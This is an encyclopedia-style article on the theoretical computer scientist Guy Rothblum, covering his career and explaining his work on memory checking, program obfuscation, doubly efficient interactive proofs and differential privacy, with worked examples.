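# Guy Rothblum: career and work in cryptography, data privacy and trustworthy machine learning

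## Who is Guy Rothblum, and where has he worked?

Guy N. Rothblum is an Israeli-American theoretical computer scientist who works on cryptography, protecting personal data in statistics, and the reliability of machine-learning predictions. He proves theorems about what computers can do and what resources they need. Many of these theorems concern people who must rely on a machine, a data holder or a program they cannot fully trust. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and joined the faculty of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, in 2016. By 2024 he was publishing as a researcher at Apple. His entry in dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography, listed 77 conference papers and 11 journal articles by July 2025.

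In *Guy Rothblum*, the Blavatnik Awards profile for a prize he won in 2020, Rothblum describes his research programme as asking whether people can "harness the power of modern computing without compromising individuals' privacy" and without losing control over their data and computations.

### Studies in Israel and at MIT

Rothblum finished a BA in computer science at the Open University of Israel in 1999. He then served in the technological research and development wing of the Israel Defense Forces, and completed an MSc at the Weizmann Institute in 2005, according to the institute's biography of him. His MSc adviser was the cryptographer Moni Naor, and the two worked on a problem called online memory checking.

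In *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking* (2005), Naor and Rothblum studied a user who stores a file of n bits on a remote server that may corrupt it. The user has a small private memory of s bits and wants to catch any error when the server returns a wrong value, while reading only t bits from the server for each request. The user could keep the whole file at home, so that s equals n, or keep a short fingerprint of the file and reread all of it for each request, so that t equals n. Naor and Rothblum proved that if the server has unlimited computing power, the product s × t must be at least proportional to n.

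A server with limited computing power is easier to check. Naor and four colleagues had shown in 1991 that about log n reads per request are then enough, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert). The 2005 paper proved that one-way functions are also necessary, because any checker that beats the s × t bound even slightly can be turned into one. In 2009, Rothblum, Naor, Cynthia Dwork and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed that a checker that decides in advance where to look needs on the order of log n / log log n reads, close to the number the known method uses. Elette Boyle, Ilan Komargodski and Neekon Vafa extended that bound to all checkers in 2023.

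After Weizmann, Rothblum went to MIT, where he wrote a thesis on handing work to untrusted machines, *Delegating Computation Reliably*. He probably received his doctorate in 2009, the year listed by Weizmann, dblp and *Guy Rothblum*, his visitor page at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Guy N. Rothblum* lists 2010. The Weizmann biography counts an internship in the autumn of 2009 as part of his doctoral studies, so he may have finished the thesis late that year and completed some formality in 2010.

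Several of his lasting collaborations began in these years. His doctoral supervisor was Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner with posts at both MIT and Weizmann. She helped invent interactive proofs, in which a verifier tests a prover's claim by asking random questions. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer, wrote two papers with Goldwasser and Rothblum in 2008, while he was a student. Salil Vadhan, a complexity theorist at Harvard, became a co-author in 2009. Cynthia Dwork worked at the Microsoft laboratory in Silicon Valley where Rothblum was an intern in autumn 2009. She helped invent differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Omer Reingold, best known for proving that a computer with very little memory can tell whether two points of a network are connected, first published with Rothblum in 2009 and was later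 his colleague at Microsoft.

### Princeton, Microsoft, Samsung, Weizmann and Apple

Rothblum next held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton University with Boaz Barak, another cryptographer. He then spent three years at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Keeping data private in a public world* (2017), his team's task at Microsoft was to work out how privacy and cryptography affect new technology.

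The Silicon Valley laboratory had about 50 researchers, 15 of them in theory, according to *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), a post on the theorists' blog Computational Complexity. Staff learned on 18 September 2014 that the next day would be the last, according to *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014), a bulletin of the Computing Research Association (CRA). In a reply to Reingold's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014), a postdoc who had left two months earlier thanked the people he had worked with there, including Rothblum. The closure therefore probably ended Rothblum's post as well. Counting back three years gives a start in 2011, which fits the Princeton fellowship, but this rests on matching dates, not on any statement by Rothblum or Microsoft.

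Rothblum next worked at Samsung Research America. The Blavatnik Awards list the post without dates. He gave Samsung as his affiliation when he served on the programme committee for the January 2016 Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC), and Computer Hope's *Omer Reingold* places Reingold at the same company in 2015 and 2016. Rothblum must have worked there between the Microsoft closure and October 2016, when he joined Weizmann's Department of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics. He was an associate professor there by 2020.

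His move to Apple is harder to date. His first paper with an Apple team, on collecting statistics from users' devices, appeared in July 2023. The July 2024 version, *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), lists Apple as Rothblum's only affiliation. It also marks two other contributors, but not Rothblum, as having done the research "while at Apple", which suggests that he was on the staff when that version appeared. *Apple Workshop on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* also puts "Apple" after his name in the programme entry for his talk. Apple (2025) listed a paper of his for its 2025 workshop with no outside institution beside his name, although it gave institutions for university guests.

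It is unclear whether he gave up the Weizmann post. Technion's *Congratulations to Prof. Ron Rothblum* (2026), a notice of 19 July 2026 about an award he shared with his brother Ron, places him at the Weizmann Institute and does not mention Apple. He also kept publishing with the Weizmann theorist Oded Goldreich into 2025. The simplest reading is that he kept his professorship while working for Apple. But the notice is weak evidence, because it is mainly about Ron and the Technion may have copied an old affiliation. There is also less evidence that he was at Apple after 2025. Apple does not name him among the people it thanks for its 2026 workshop, though the list is explicitly incomplete. His job title at Apple is also unclear, because his papers from there give only the company's name.

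### Hiding how a program works

Between 2007 and 2014, Rothblum wrote a series of papers on obfuscation, which is rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. A good obfuscator would let a company sell software without disclosing its method, or let a person share a program that uses a secret key without revealing the key.

*Securely Obfuscating Re-Encryption* (2007), which Rothblum wrote with Susan Hohenberger, Abhi Shelat and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, describes a program that a mail server can use to turn messages encrypted for Alice into messages encrypted for Bob. The obvious program decrypts each message with Alice's key and encrypts it again for Bob, so anyone who reads the program gets her key. The paper's version does the same conversion, but reading it is no more use to an attacker than being able to run it.

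The sealed box is the standard cryptographers first set for obfuscation in general, and they called it virtual black-box security. It requires that an attacker learn nothing from the rewritten code that they couldn't learn by feeding inputs to the program and looking at the outputs. In 2001 Barak, Vadhan, Goldreich and four colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this standard for every program. They designed programs that output a secret when given a working copy of themselves as input. Anyone who holds the code can supply that copy, however scrambled the code is, but someone with access only to a sealed box has no copy to feed in.

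Goldwasser and Rothblum responded with a weaker aim in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007). They allowed the obfuscated program to leak information, but no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. Any secret that can be read off the obfuscated program can therefore be read off every other such program too.

Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that, for efficient obfuscators, best-possible obfuscation is equivalent to an existing notion, indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation means that if two programs C₁ and C₂ have the same size and behave identically, no efficient attacker can distinguish their obfuscated versions, Obf(C₁) and Obf(C₂).

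An indistinguishability obfuscator also gives best-possible security. If an attacker learns something from Obf(C₁), someone who holds only C₂, any program with the same size and behaviour as C₁, can obfuscate C₂ and run the same attack on Obf(C₂). The result must be essentially the same, since otherwise the attack would distinguish the two obfuscated programs. So anything Obf(C₁) reveals can also be learned from C₂. The converse holds too. Best-possible security covers an attacker who simply copies out the whole obfuscated program, so someone holding only C₂ must be able to produce a convincing imitation of Obf(C₁). The same procedure must also produce a convincing imitation of Obf(C₂). Both obfuscated programs are therefore indistinguishable from the same imitation, and so from each other.

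The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation requires that two scrambled programs look alike, which does not guarantee that either hides anything. The equivalence proved in 2007 means that no other program of the same size for the same task would hide more. A user still cannot be sure that a particular secret is safe, because every program for the task might expose it. The same paper also showed that if the guarantee had to hold against attackers with unlimited computing power, the hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most theorists believe to be impossible.

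Rothblum wrote two further papers with Goldwasser that changed what the attacker can see. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), written with Kalai, the program comes with simple hardware devices, one for each bit of the input. Each device holds two keys, releases the one its user asks for and destroys the other. The released keys let the user run an encrypted form of the program on a single input, after which the program is useless. *How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage* (2012) gives a general method for protecting a program on a machine that an attacker can partly observe, without special hardware. The method splits the program into small steps. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that an attacker who extracts a limited number of bits about each step, over as many runs as they like, learns nothing beyond the inputs and outputs.

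In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for an indistinguishability obfuscator that handles all programs, but they could not yet prove it secure, even in an idealised setting. *Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation for All Circuits via Generic Graded Encoding* (posted in 2013, published in 2014) describes a different obfuscator, inspired by theirs, which Zvika Brakerski and Rothblum proved secure in an idealised setting. A graded encoding hides numbers while letting anyone add them, multiply them a fixed number of times and test whether the end result is zero. Brakerski and Rothblum wrote a simple program as a chain of small tables, with one input bit selecting the entry at each step, and encoded the tables so that an attacker cannot usefully combine pieces that belong to different inputs. They then used homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to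 extend this to all programs of reasonable size.

In the idealised model, the attacker can perform only the permitted operations on the encodings. The obfuscator then meets the full black-box standard, assuming certain search problems are hard enough, and it achieves indistinguishability obfuscation even without that assumption. This does not contradict the 2001 impossibility theorem. Every program in the model has to consult an outside party that performs the operations, so nobody has a self-contained copy to feed back in as input. The result therefore rules out a broad class of attacks, but any real system has to replace the outside party with an actual encoding, which the proof does not cover.

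The distinction mattered in practice because cryptanalysts later broke several of the proposed encodings. Cryptographers were already divided over obfuscation. According to CPS-VO's *CRII*, the summary of a Berkeley research project that began in 2015, obfuscation had "drastically changed what cryptographers thought as feasible". On the blog Windows on Theory, Rothblum hosted a guest post by the cryptographer Ran Canetti about a leading conference whose reviewers had that year held obfuscation papers to "a somewhat higher standard" because so little was understood. Since 2020, when Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai announced a construction based on well-studied assumptions, the main obstacle to using indistinguishability obfuscation has been the enormous amount of computation it requires.

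### Honours and editorial work

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 2007 | One of the top three papers at TCC, for *Securely Obfuscating Re-Encryption* |
| 2008 | Symantec Graduate Fellowship |
| 2009–2010 | Computing Innovation Postdoctoral Fellowship |
| 2018 | Morris L. Levinson Prize in Mathematics, Weizmann Institute |
| 2018 (year of the call) | European Research Council Consolidator Grant, *Foundations of Verifiable Computing* |
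| 2019 | Amazon Research Award |
| 2020 | Blavatnik Award for Young Scientists in Israel, faculty category |
| 2026 | STOC 10-year Test of Time Award, with Omer Reingold and Ron Rothblum |

CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, doesn't name the investigator on the European grant, only the 2018 call and a host institution in Rehovot. The project was almost certainly Rothblum's, since he wrote or co-wrote 21 of the 39 publications listed in CORDIS's *Foundations of Verifiable Computing*, more than twice as many as anyone else. Those papers date from 2019 to 2024, which roughly indicates when the grant was in use.

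Rothblum has also edited the proceedings of two conferences. He and Hoeteck Wee edited the four volumes for TCC 2023, a cryptography conference held in Taipei. He was the sole editor for the 2024 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), held at Harvard. FORC includes work on privacy and fairness, which his research had been moving toward since about 2018.

Rothblum's latest honour is for a paper from his Samsung years, *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*. In it, he, his brother and Reingold showed how to check a long computation in a handful of exchanges. The paper appeared in 2016 at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences. In 2026 SIGACT, the professional body behind STOC, gave 10-year awards to this paper and two others from the 2016 meeting.

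## How can a weak computer check the work of a strong one?

Anyone who rents computing power, or borrows it from strangers, may get back a wrong answer. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a paper first presented in 2008, gives the example of SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A volunteer could skip the search and report that a recording contained nothing. The organisers would gain nothing by handing out the search if they had to repeat it themselves, so they need a check that takes much less computation than the search.

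An interactive proof lets a weak computer, the verifier, check the work of a strong one, the prover. The prover claims that a statement is true, for example that a certain program outputs 1 on a certain input. The verifier exchanges messages with the prover, choosing some of its own messages at random, and then accepts or rejects. Completeness requires that if the statement is true, a prover that follows the rules gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that if the statement is false, no prover, whatever its strategy, can get the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3.

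The exact thresholds matter little, because repeating the exchange with fresh random choices makes errors as rare as needed. In Rothblum's delegation protocols, an honest prover always succeeds, and soundness holds even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, without any unproven assumption. Cryptographers also use a weaker kind of proof, called an argument, which is sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power.

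### Why the classical theorem did not help

In the early 1990s, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff, Noam Nisan and Adi Shamir proved the most famous result about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE. They showed that a verifier running in polynomial time can check any statement that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. "Polynomial" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. But the honest prover in their protocol needs exponential time, which is too long for any real server.

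Using the protocol only on easy problems does not fix this. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the honest prover still needs more than polynomial time even when the computation uses very little memory. Their 2008 paper therefore required the honest prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier to run in time close to the length of the input. Researchers now call such a protocol a doubly efficient interactive proof.

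A verifier allowed any polynomial running time could solve these problems alone, so the proof only saves time. If a computation takes n³ steps on an input of length n, an input of a million items takes 10¹⁸ steps, while a nearly linear check takes a million steps times a modest factor. The paper's subtitle, *Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, refers to the prover's limited computing power. Earlier theory gave the honest prover unlimited power and named him Merlin, whereas a muggle, in the Harry Potter books, is a person without magic.

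### Checking a sum at one random point

The main tool in the 2008 protocol is the sum-check, which Lund and his co-authors invented. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of points while evaluating the polynomial at only one.

A small example uses the field with 11 elements, which is the numbers 0 to 10 with arithmetic that wraps around at 11, so 13 counts as 2. Let g(x, y) = x + y + xy. The prover claims to know the sum of g over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the true sum is 5.

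The honest prover sums g over y only, leaving x as a variable X, and sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3X + 1. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 5, then picks a random element of the field, say 4. At X = 4 the polynomial equals 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The claim about four points has now become a claim about two, g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 2. The prover then sends g(4, Y) = 5Y + 4. The verifier checks that the values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 add up to 2 and picks another random element, say 3. At Y = 3 the polynomial equals 19, which is 8 modulo 11. The verifier computes g(4, 3) itself, also gets 8, and accepts.

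The table sets this beside a prover who claims that the sum is 6.

| Step | Honest prover, claims 5 | Cheating prover, claims 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends | 3X + 1 | 4X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Value at random point 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Prover sends | 5Y + 4 | 9Y + 4 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 9 = 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Value at random point 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Verifier computes g(4, 3) = 8 | accepts | rejects |

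The cheat cannot send 3X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 and not 6. Any other line meets 3X + 1 in at most one point. The cheat therefore has at most one chance in 11 that the verifier's random point is the one where the two lines agree, which would turn the false claim into a true one. Otherwise the claim stays false, and the cheat gets one more chance in 11 in the next round. The probability of success is at most 2/11. (The exact maximum is 21/121, slightly less.)

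In general, the chance that a cheating prover succeeds is at most the number of variables times the highest degree in any variable, divided by the size of the field. A large enough field makes this chance as small as needed. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

To apply the sum-check to a whole computation, Goldwasser and colleagues write the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers in a finite field. The circuit has size S (its number of gates) and depth d, and it is divided into layers. Layer 0 holds the output, layer d holds the n input values, and every gate in layer i − 1 takes its two numbers from layer i.

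The prover runs the circuit and encodes each layer as a polynomial. Suppose a layer has two gates, labelled 0 and 1, with values 3 and 5. Its polynomial is the line V(x) = 3 + 2x, which is also defined at every other element of the field. In a larger layer, each label has several coordinates, and Vᵢ is the unique polynomial of suitably low degree that matches every gate value in layer i. Two different low-degree polynomials over a large field have the same value at only a small fraction of points, so a single wrong gate value changes the encoding almost everywhere, and a check at one random point will probably reveal it.

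Adjacent layers obey a simple formula. Let addᵢ(u, v, w) equal 1 if gate u in layer i − 1 adds gates v and w of layer i, in that order, and 0 otherwise. Define multᵢ in the same way for multiplication. Then

Vᵢ₋₁(u) = Σ [ addᵢ(u, v, w) · (Vᵢ(v) + Vᵢ(w)) + multᵢ(u, v, w) · Vᵢ(v) · Vᵢ(w) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates v and w in layer i. Only the pair that actually feeds gate u contributes. At a point that is not a gate label, Vᵢ₋₁ is a weighted sum of gate values, with weights the verifier can compute. So a claim about Vᵢ₋₁ at any point is a claim about a large sum, and the sum-check applies.

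The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover states the output, which is a claim about V₀ at one point.
2. The two parties run the sum-check on the formula. It leaves the verifier with one expression to check at random points v and w, and for that it needs V₁(v) and V₁(w).
3. The prover sends a polynomial that describes V₁ along the line through v and w. The verifier reads the two values off it and uses them to check the expression. It then picks a random point on the line and keeps only the claim about V₁ at that point.
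4. They repeat this for each layer until the remaining claim concerns V_d. This polynomial depends only on the input, so the verifier computes the value without help.

Without the line in step 3, the number of claims would double with every layer. If the output is wrong, the first claim is false, and each layer gives the prover only a tiny chance of turning it into a true one. The claim is therefore almost always still false at the input layer, where the verifier detects this.

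The verifier still has to evaluate polynomial versions of addᵢ and multᵢ, which describe the circuit's wiring, but it has no time to read the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require that a program using very little memory can generate the circuit, a condition they call log-space uniformity. The verifier asks the prover for the wiring values it needs, and the prover proves them correct with a version of the same protocol designed for low-memory computations. For other circuits, the verifier can do the slow evaluation before the input arrives, but it must repeat it for every new proof.

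The honest prover runs in time polynomial in S. In the 2008 conference version, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum give the verifier's time as about (n + d) · polylog(S) and the communication as d · polylog(S), where polylog(S) is a fixed power of the logarithm of S. The full version gives a looser bound on the verifier's time, n · poly(d, log S).

Both bounds grow with depth, so the protocol is useful mainly for computations with shallow circuits. Many problems, such as matrix multiplication, have shallow circuits because they split into parts that can be computed at the same time. When each step depends on the one before, the depth is close to the running time and the verifier saves little or no time.

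Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler wrote the first implementation of the protocol in 2012 and made the prover faster. Three more systems based on it had appeared by 2013. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls the protocol the foundation of the most recent models of verifiable computing, including ZK-SNARKs, which are short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. This claim is probably too broad, because Goldwasser and colleagues note that other delegation systems rest on different theory.

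### Reading only part of the input

The 2008 verifier still has to read the whole input, which is too slow if the input is a huge data set on someone else's server. In *Interactive proofs of proximity* (2013), Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson designed proofs for a verifier that reads only a small part of the input.

Such a verifier cannot detect a change to a bit it never reads, so soundness has to be weaker. The verifier must still accept every correct input, but it only has to reject inputs that are ε-far from correct, meaning that more than a fraction ε of their bits would have to change to make them correct. With a billion bits and ε = 1%, the verifier will probably catch an input that needs more than ten million corrections, but it may accept one that needs fewer.

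Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, explains how the construction extends the 2008 protocol. The layer-by-layer check ends with a claim about the input's polynomial at one random point, and the verifier would have to read the whole input to test it. Checking only that the input is close to a string satisfying the claim is not enough, because a bad input may also be very close to such a string. Rothblum and his co-authors therefore run many copies of the protocol in parallel, each producing its own claim. With enough copies, it is very unlikely that any string close to a bad input satisfies all the claims. Another protocol then checks whether the input is close to a string that satisfies them all, reading only a small part of the input.

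The verifier can read less of the input if it receives more bits. For shallow circuits, the number of bits it reads times the number it receives is slightly more than n. Ignoring the smaller factors, a verifier with a trillion-bit input could read about a million bits and receive about a million. Under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, the product cannot fall below about n for some problems. Rothblum and his brother Ron later reduced the smaller factors.

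### A fixed number of rounds

The 2008 protocol also needs many exchanges, roughly d times the logarithm of the circuit's size, and each exchange over a network adds a delay, however small the message. In *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (2020), the full version of their 2016 paper, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum reduced this to a constant number of exchanges for computations that run in polynomial time and use limited memory, however deep their circuits are.

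For a computation that uses memory s on an input of length n, and for any small constant δ, the verifier's time is nearly n plus poly(s) · n^δ. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the number of rounds does not depend on n. When the memory is a small power of n, earlier protocols for the same problems needed an exponential-time prover and a number of rounds that grew with the input. The constant number of rounds can still be large, and Goldreich's 2017 survey, *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, gives a number that grows exponentially as δ shrinks.

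The protocol starts by cutting a long computation into k shorter segments. The prover sends snapshots of the machine's memory, taken at regular intervals, and must then prove that each snapshot leads to the next. Checking every segment separately would save no work. Checking a random few is unsafe, because if one segment in a thousand is false and the verifier checks ten, it will miss the false one 99% of the time. Reingold and the Rothblums therefore needed batch verification, a way to check all k claims together with much less than k times the work of checking one.

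Goldreich explains the method for a simpler case, in which each true claim has exactly one valid written proof. The prover arranges the k proofs as the rows of a table, in a format that lets a reader test a proof by looking at only a few positions. The check has three steps:

1. The prover sends a short checksum for each column. Two columns with the same checksum are either identical or differ in more than r places.
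2. The verifier picks a few columns at random and receives them in full. It compares them with the checksums and tests every row at those positions.
3. The verifier picks about k/r rows at random and receives them in full. It checks that each row is a valid proof and agrees with the columns.

Suppose one of the claims is false. If the prover has altered some column in more than r places, one of the random rows will probably reveal the change. Otherwise, the checksums allow only one version of each column, so the prover was committed to its columns before it knew which positions the verifier would test. The row for the false claim then fails its test. With r equal to √k, checking 10,000 claims takes roughly as much communication as 100 full proofs, plus a few bits per claim. Applying the same idea again to the selected rows reduces the communication further.

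This works only if each true claim has one valid proof. With several, the prover could switch rows from one proof to another after seeing the verifier's choices, and every row would still pass. The segments of a computation need interactive proofs rather than written ones, so Reingold and the Rothblums defined an interactive version of uniqueness, called an unambiguous interactive proof, in which a prover who departs from the prescribed messages will probably fail even when the statement is true.

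The sum-check already has this property. In the example above, a prover with the correct sum of 5 could send 5X instead of 3X + 1, since the values of 5X at 0 and 1 also add to 5. But the two lines agree only at X = 6, so unless the random point is 6, the prover then has to defend a false claim.

Reingold and the Rothblums start with proofs for very short computations, batch them into proofs for computations k times as long, and repeat. If k is a small fixed power of n, a constant number of repetitions covers any polynomial running time. Each repetition must produce a proof that is still essentially unambiguous and that the verifier can check by reading only a few bits of the messages. Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues independently introduced interactive proofs that can be checked by reading only a few bits, which they called interactive oracle proofs. In its citation honouring the paper in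 2026, SIGACT credited both the constant-round result and ideas that "influenced later work on succinct, oracle-based, and unconditionally sound verification".

The 2016 batching method needs communication that grows at least in proportion to k, the number of claims. Berger, Goyal, Kalai and colleagues (2025) reduced this growth to a power of log k, provided that the verifier's own computation is shallow. But the number of rounds in their method also grows with a power of log k, so it does not replace the 2016 method where the number of rounds must stay fixed.

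The dependence on memory comes partly from the snapshots, each as large as the memory itself. In Goldreich's account, the 2016 protocol works up to a memory of about √n. No protocol can go far beyond n, because a computer can solve any problem that has a doubly efficient interactive proof in nearly linear memory, by going through every possible conversation and reusing the same space. Problems that need more memory require arguments, which rely on cryptographic assumptions. In 2017 Goldreich listed the range between √n and n as open. According to CORDIS, a stated aim of Rothblum's European grant was a complete account of what doubly efficient interactive proofs can do.

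### Arithmetic with rounding errors

All these protocols need exact arithmetic in a finite field, but scientific software and machine learning mostly use decimals that the computer rounds at every step. The usual remedy is to scale and round the numbers to fit the field. The proof then verifies the rounded computation, but does not directly show how close its result is to the true one.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2008 protocol to circuits over the complex numbers, with both parties rounding. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within a set distance of the exact output, and almost always rejects an answer that is off by more than a second, larger distance. It may accept or reject an answer in between.

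Simply allowing a small error in each check of the old protocol would be unsafe. In a finite field, a false claim survives only if the random point is one of the few where two polynomials are exactly equal. With complex numbers, the two polynomials can be close at a random point without being equal, so a cheater can shrink the error a little in every round until it falls within the tolerance. Earlier in 2026, Bitan and colleagues had controlled this problem for the sum-check alone and left it open for circuits.

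Das and colleagues solved it for circuits with two changes. First, they label the gates with complex roots of unity, which lie on the circle of radius 1, where their error bounds hold. The line in step 3 of the 2008 protocol would leave that circle, so they instead combine the two claims in a sum weighted by a random root of unity. Second, they set the tolerances by working backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output is still large enough to fail the verifier's final check.

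The verifier's time is still nearly linear in n, but it also grows with the circuit's depth and the number of bits in each number. The method needs a known limit on the size of the gate values. The number of extra bits of precision that is enough to guarantee the result grows roughly in proportion to depth.

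## How can statistics be drawn from personal data without exposing anyone?

A statistic can expose someone without naming them. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of its 50 employees in May and of its 51 employees in June. Anyone who knows who joined can work out that person's pay. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, which relies on adding random noise to what the data holder publishes. Rothblum has worked on it since 2009, first on how many questions a data holder can safely answer and later on how to gather statistics from people's own devices.

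### What differential privacy promises

Call two databases adjacent if they have the same number of records and differ in only one person's record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent databases x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the randomness in M. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one person's record for any other changes the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%.

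A hospital with 10,000 patients could use this method to publish the share who have diabetes. One record can change the true share by at most 0.01 percentage points. To reach ε = 0.1, the hospital adds noise with an average size of 0.1 percentage points, drawn from the Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential curve), which is small enough to keep the figure useful.

The definition limits how much taking part can reveal about a person. Whatever an attacker already knows or later finds out, they learn almost the same from the published figure as they would if one patient's record had been filled with meaningless data. People can still draw conclusions about someone from facts about the population. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. The definition also does not protect anyone from the organisation that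 holds the raw records.

A procedure that publishes the whole database with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0, so researchers keep δ extremely small.

### How privacy losses add up

Every release reduces privacy somewhat, and one person's data may be used in thousands of releases. If k analyses each satisfy the definition with the same ε and δ, adding up the parameters gives a total bound of kε and kδ. In 2010, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a much tighter bound in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*. Their main algorithm builds a summary of a database over many rounds, each time giving more weight to the questions that the last summary answered badly. They needed the tighter bound because every round uses the data again.

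They proved that, for any δ′ > 0, the k analyses together are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

If 10,000 analyses each have ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, simple addition gives a total ε of 100. That guarantee is worthless, because it allows changing one record to make an output e^100 times as likely, a factor with 44 digits. With δ′ set to one in a million, the theorem gives a total of about 5.3 + 1.0 = 6.3. This is still weak, because changing one record could make some outputs more than 500 times as likely. To bring the total down to 1, each analysis needs an ε of about 0.0018. Under simple addition, it would need an ε of 0.0001, and so about 18 times as much noise.

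The theorem works because privacy losses partly cancel. The loss from an output is the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is with a person's real record than with a substitute. Suppose Bob answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each truthfully with probability 50.25% and falsely otherwise, which gives ε = 0.01 per question. Each true answer adds 0.01 to the loss and each false one subtracts 0.01. The total averages 0.5 and typically varies by about 1 in either direction. It reaches 100 only if Bob answers every question truthfully.

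Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan showed that for any procedure with δ = 0, the average loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or roughly ε². This bound gives the second term of the formula, and the first term covers fluctuations around the average. The theorem holds even if an attacker chooses each database and each analysis after seeing the earlier results, so it covers Bob's data even when many organisations hold it and never coordinate.

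In Bob's case the average loss is half of what the formula allows. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proved that the average never exceeds that half, which lowers the total in the example from 6.3 to about 5.8. They also proposed a definition that limits the average and spread of the loss instead of capping it at ε. A procedure satisfies it if the loss has an average of μ and, for every t > 0, exceeds that average by t · τ or more with probability at most e^(−t²/2). Over k analyses, μ grows to kμ, but τ grows only to τ√k. The definition allows moderate losses on single questions but rules out the rare total failures that δ permits.

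Other researchers refined both ideas. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) gave the best possible bound on the total privacy loss from analyses that all have the same ε and δ. Bun and Steinke (2016) reworked Dwork and Rothblum's concentrated definition and noted that the 2010 proof had already essentially used the idea.

### Answering more questions than there are people

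Even with the better theorem, a data holder who adds fresh noise to every answer must add more as the number of questions grows. For a database of n people, the noise makes the answers useless once the number of questions is well above n². Avrim Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth had shown that a data holder can usefully answer far more questions than this, but their method needed all the questions in advance and an enormous amount of computation. Hardt and Rothblum's *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis* (2010) gave a faster method that takes questions one at a time.

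Their method answers counting questions, such as what share of people smoke. The data holder keeps a guess at the data, in the form of a weight for each of the N possible types of record. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal. For each question, the data holder does the following:

1. Compute the true answer from the data and add Laplace noise.
2. Compute the answer from the guess and compare the two.
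3. If they differ by no more than a set threshold, publish the answer from the guess and leave the guess unchanged.
4. Otherwise, publish the noisy true answer and correct the guess. If the guess was too high, multiply the weight of every record type that has the property by e^(−η), a number slightly below 1. If it was too low, do this to every type without the property. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

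Suppose each record shows whether a person smokes and whether they have asthma. The first guess gives each of the four combinations a weight of 25%, so the estimated share of smokers is 50%. If the true share plus noise is 21%, it differs from the estimate by more than a threshold of 5 points, so the data holder publishes 21%. With η = 0.3, the correction multiplies the weights of the two combinations that include smoking by 0.74. After all the weights are rescaled to total 100%, the estimated share of smokers is about 43%.

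The guess needs few corrections because each one brings it closer to the data by at least a fixed amount. Hardt and Rothblum measure the distance by relative entropy, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/gᵢ), where pᵢ is the true share of record type i and gᵢ is its weight in the guess. This distance starts at no more than ln N and is never negative. If the guess is wrong by at least α on a question, the correction reduces the distance by at least ηα − η², which is α²/4 when η = α/2, so there can be at most 4 ln N / α² corrections.

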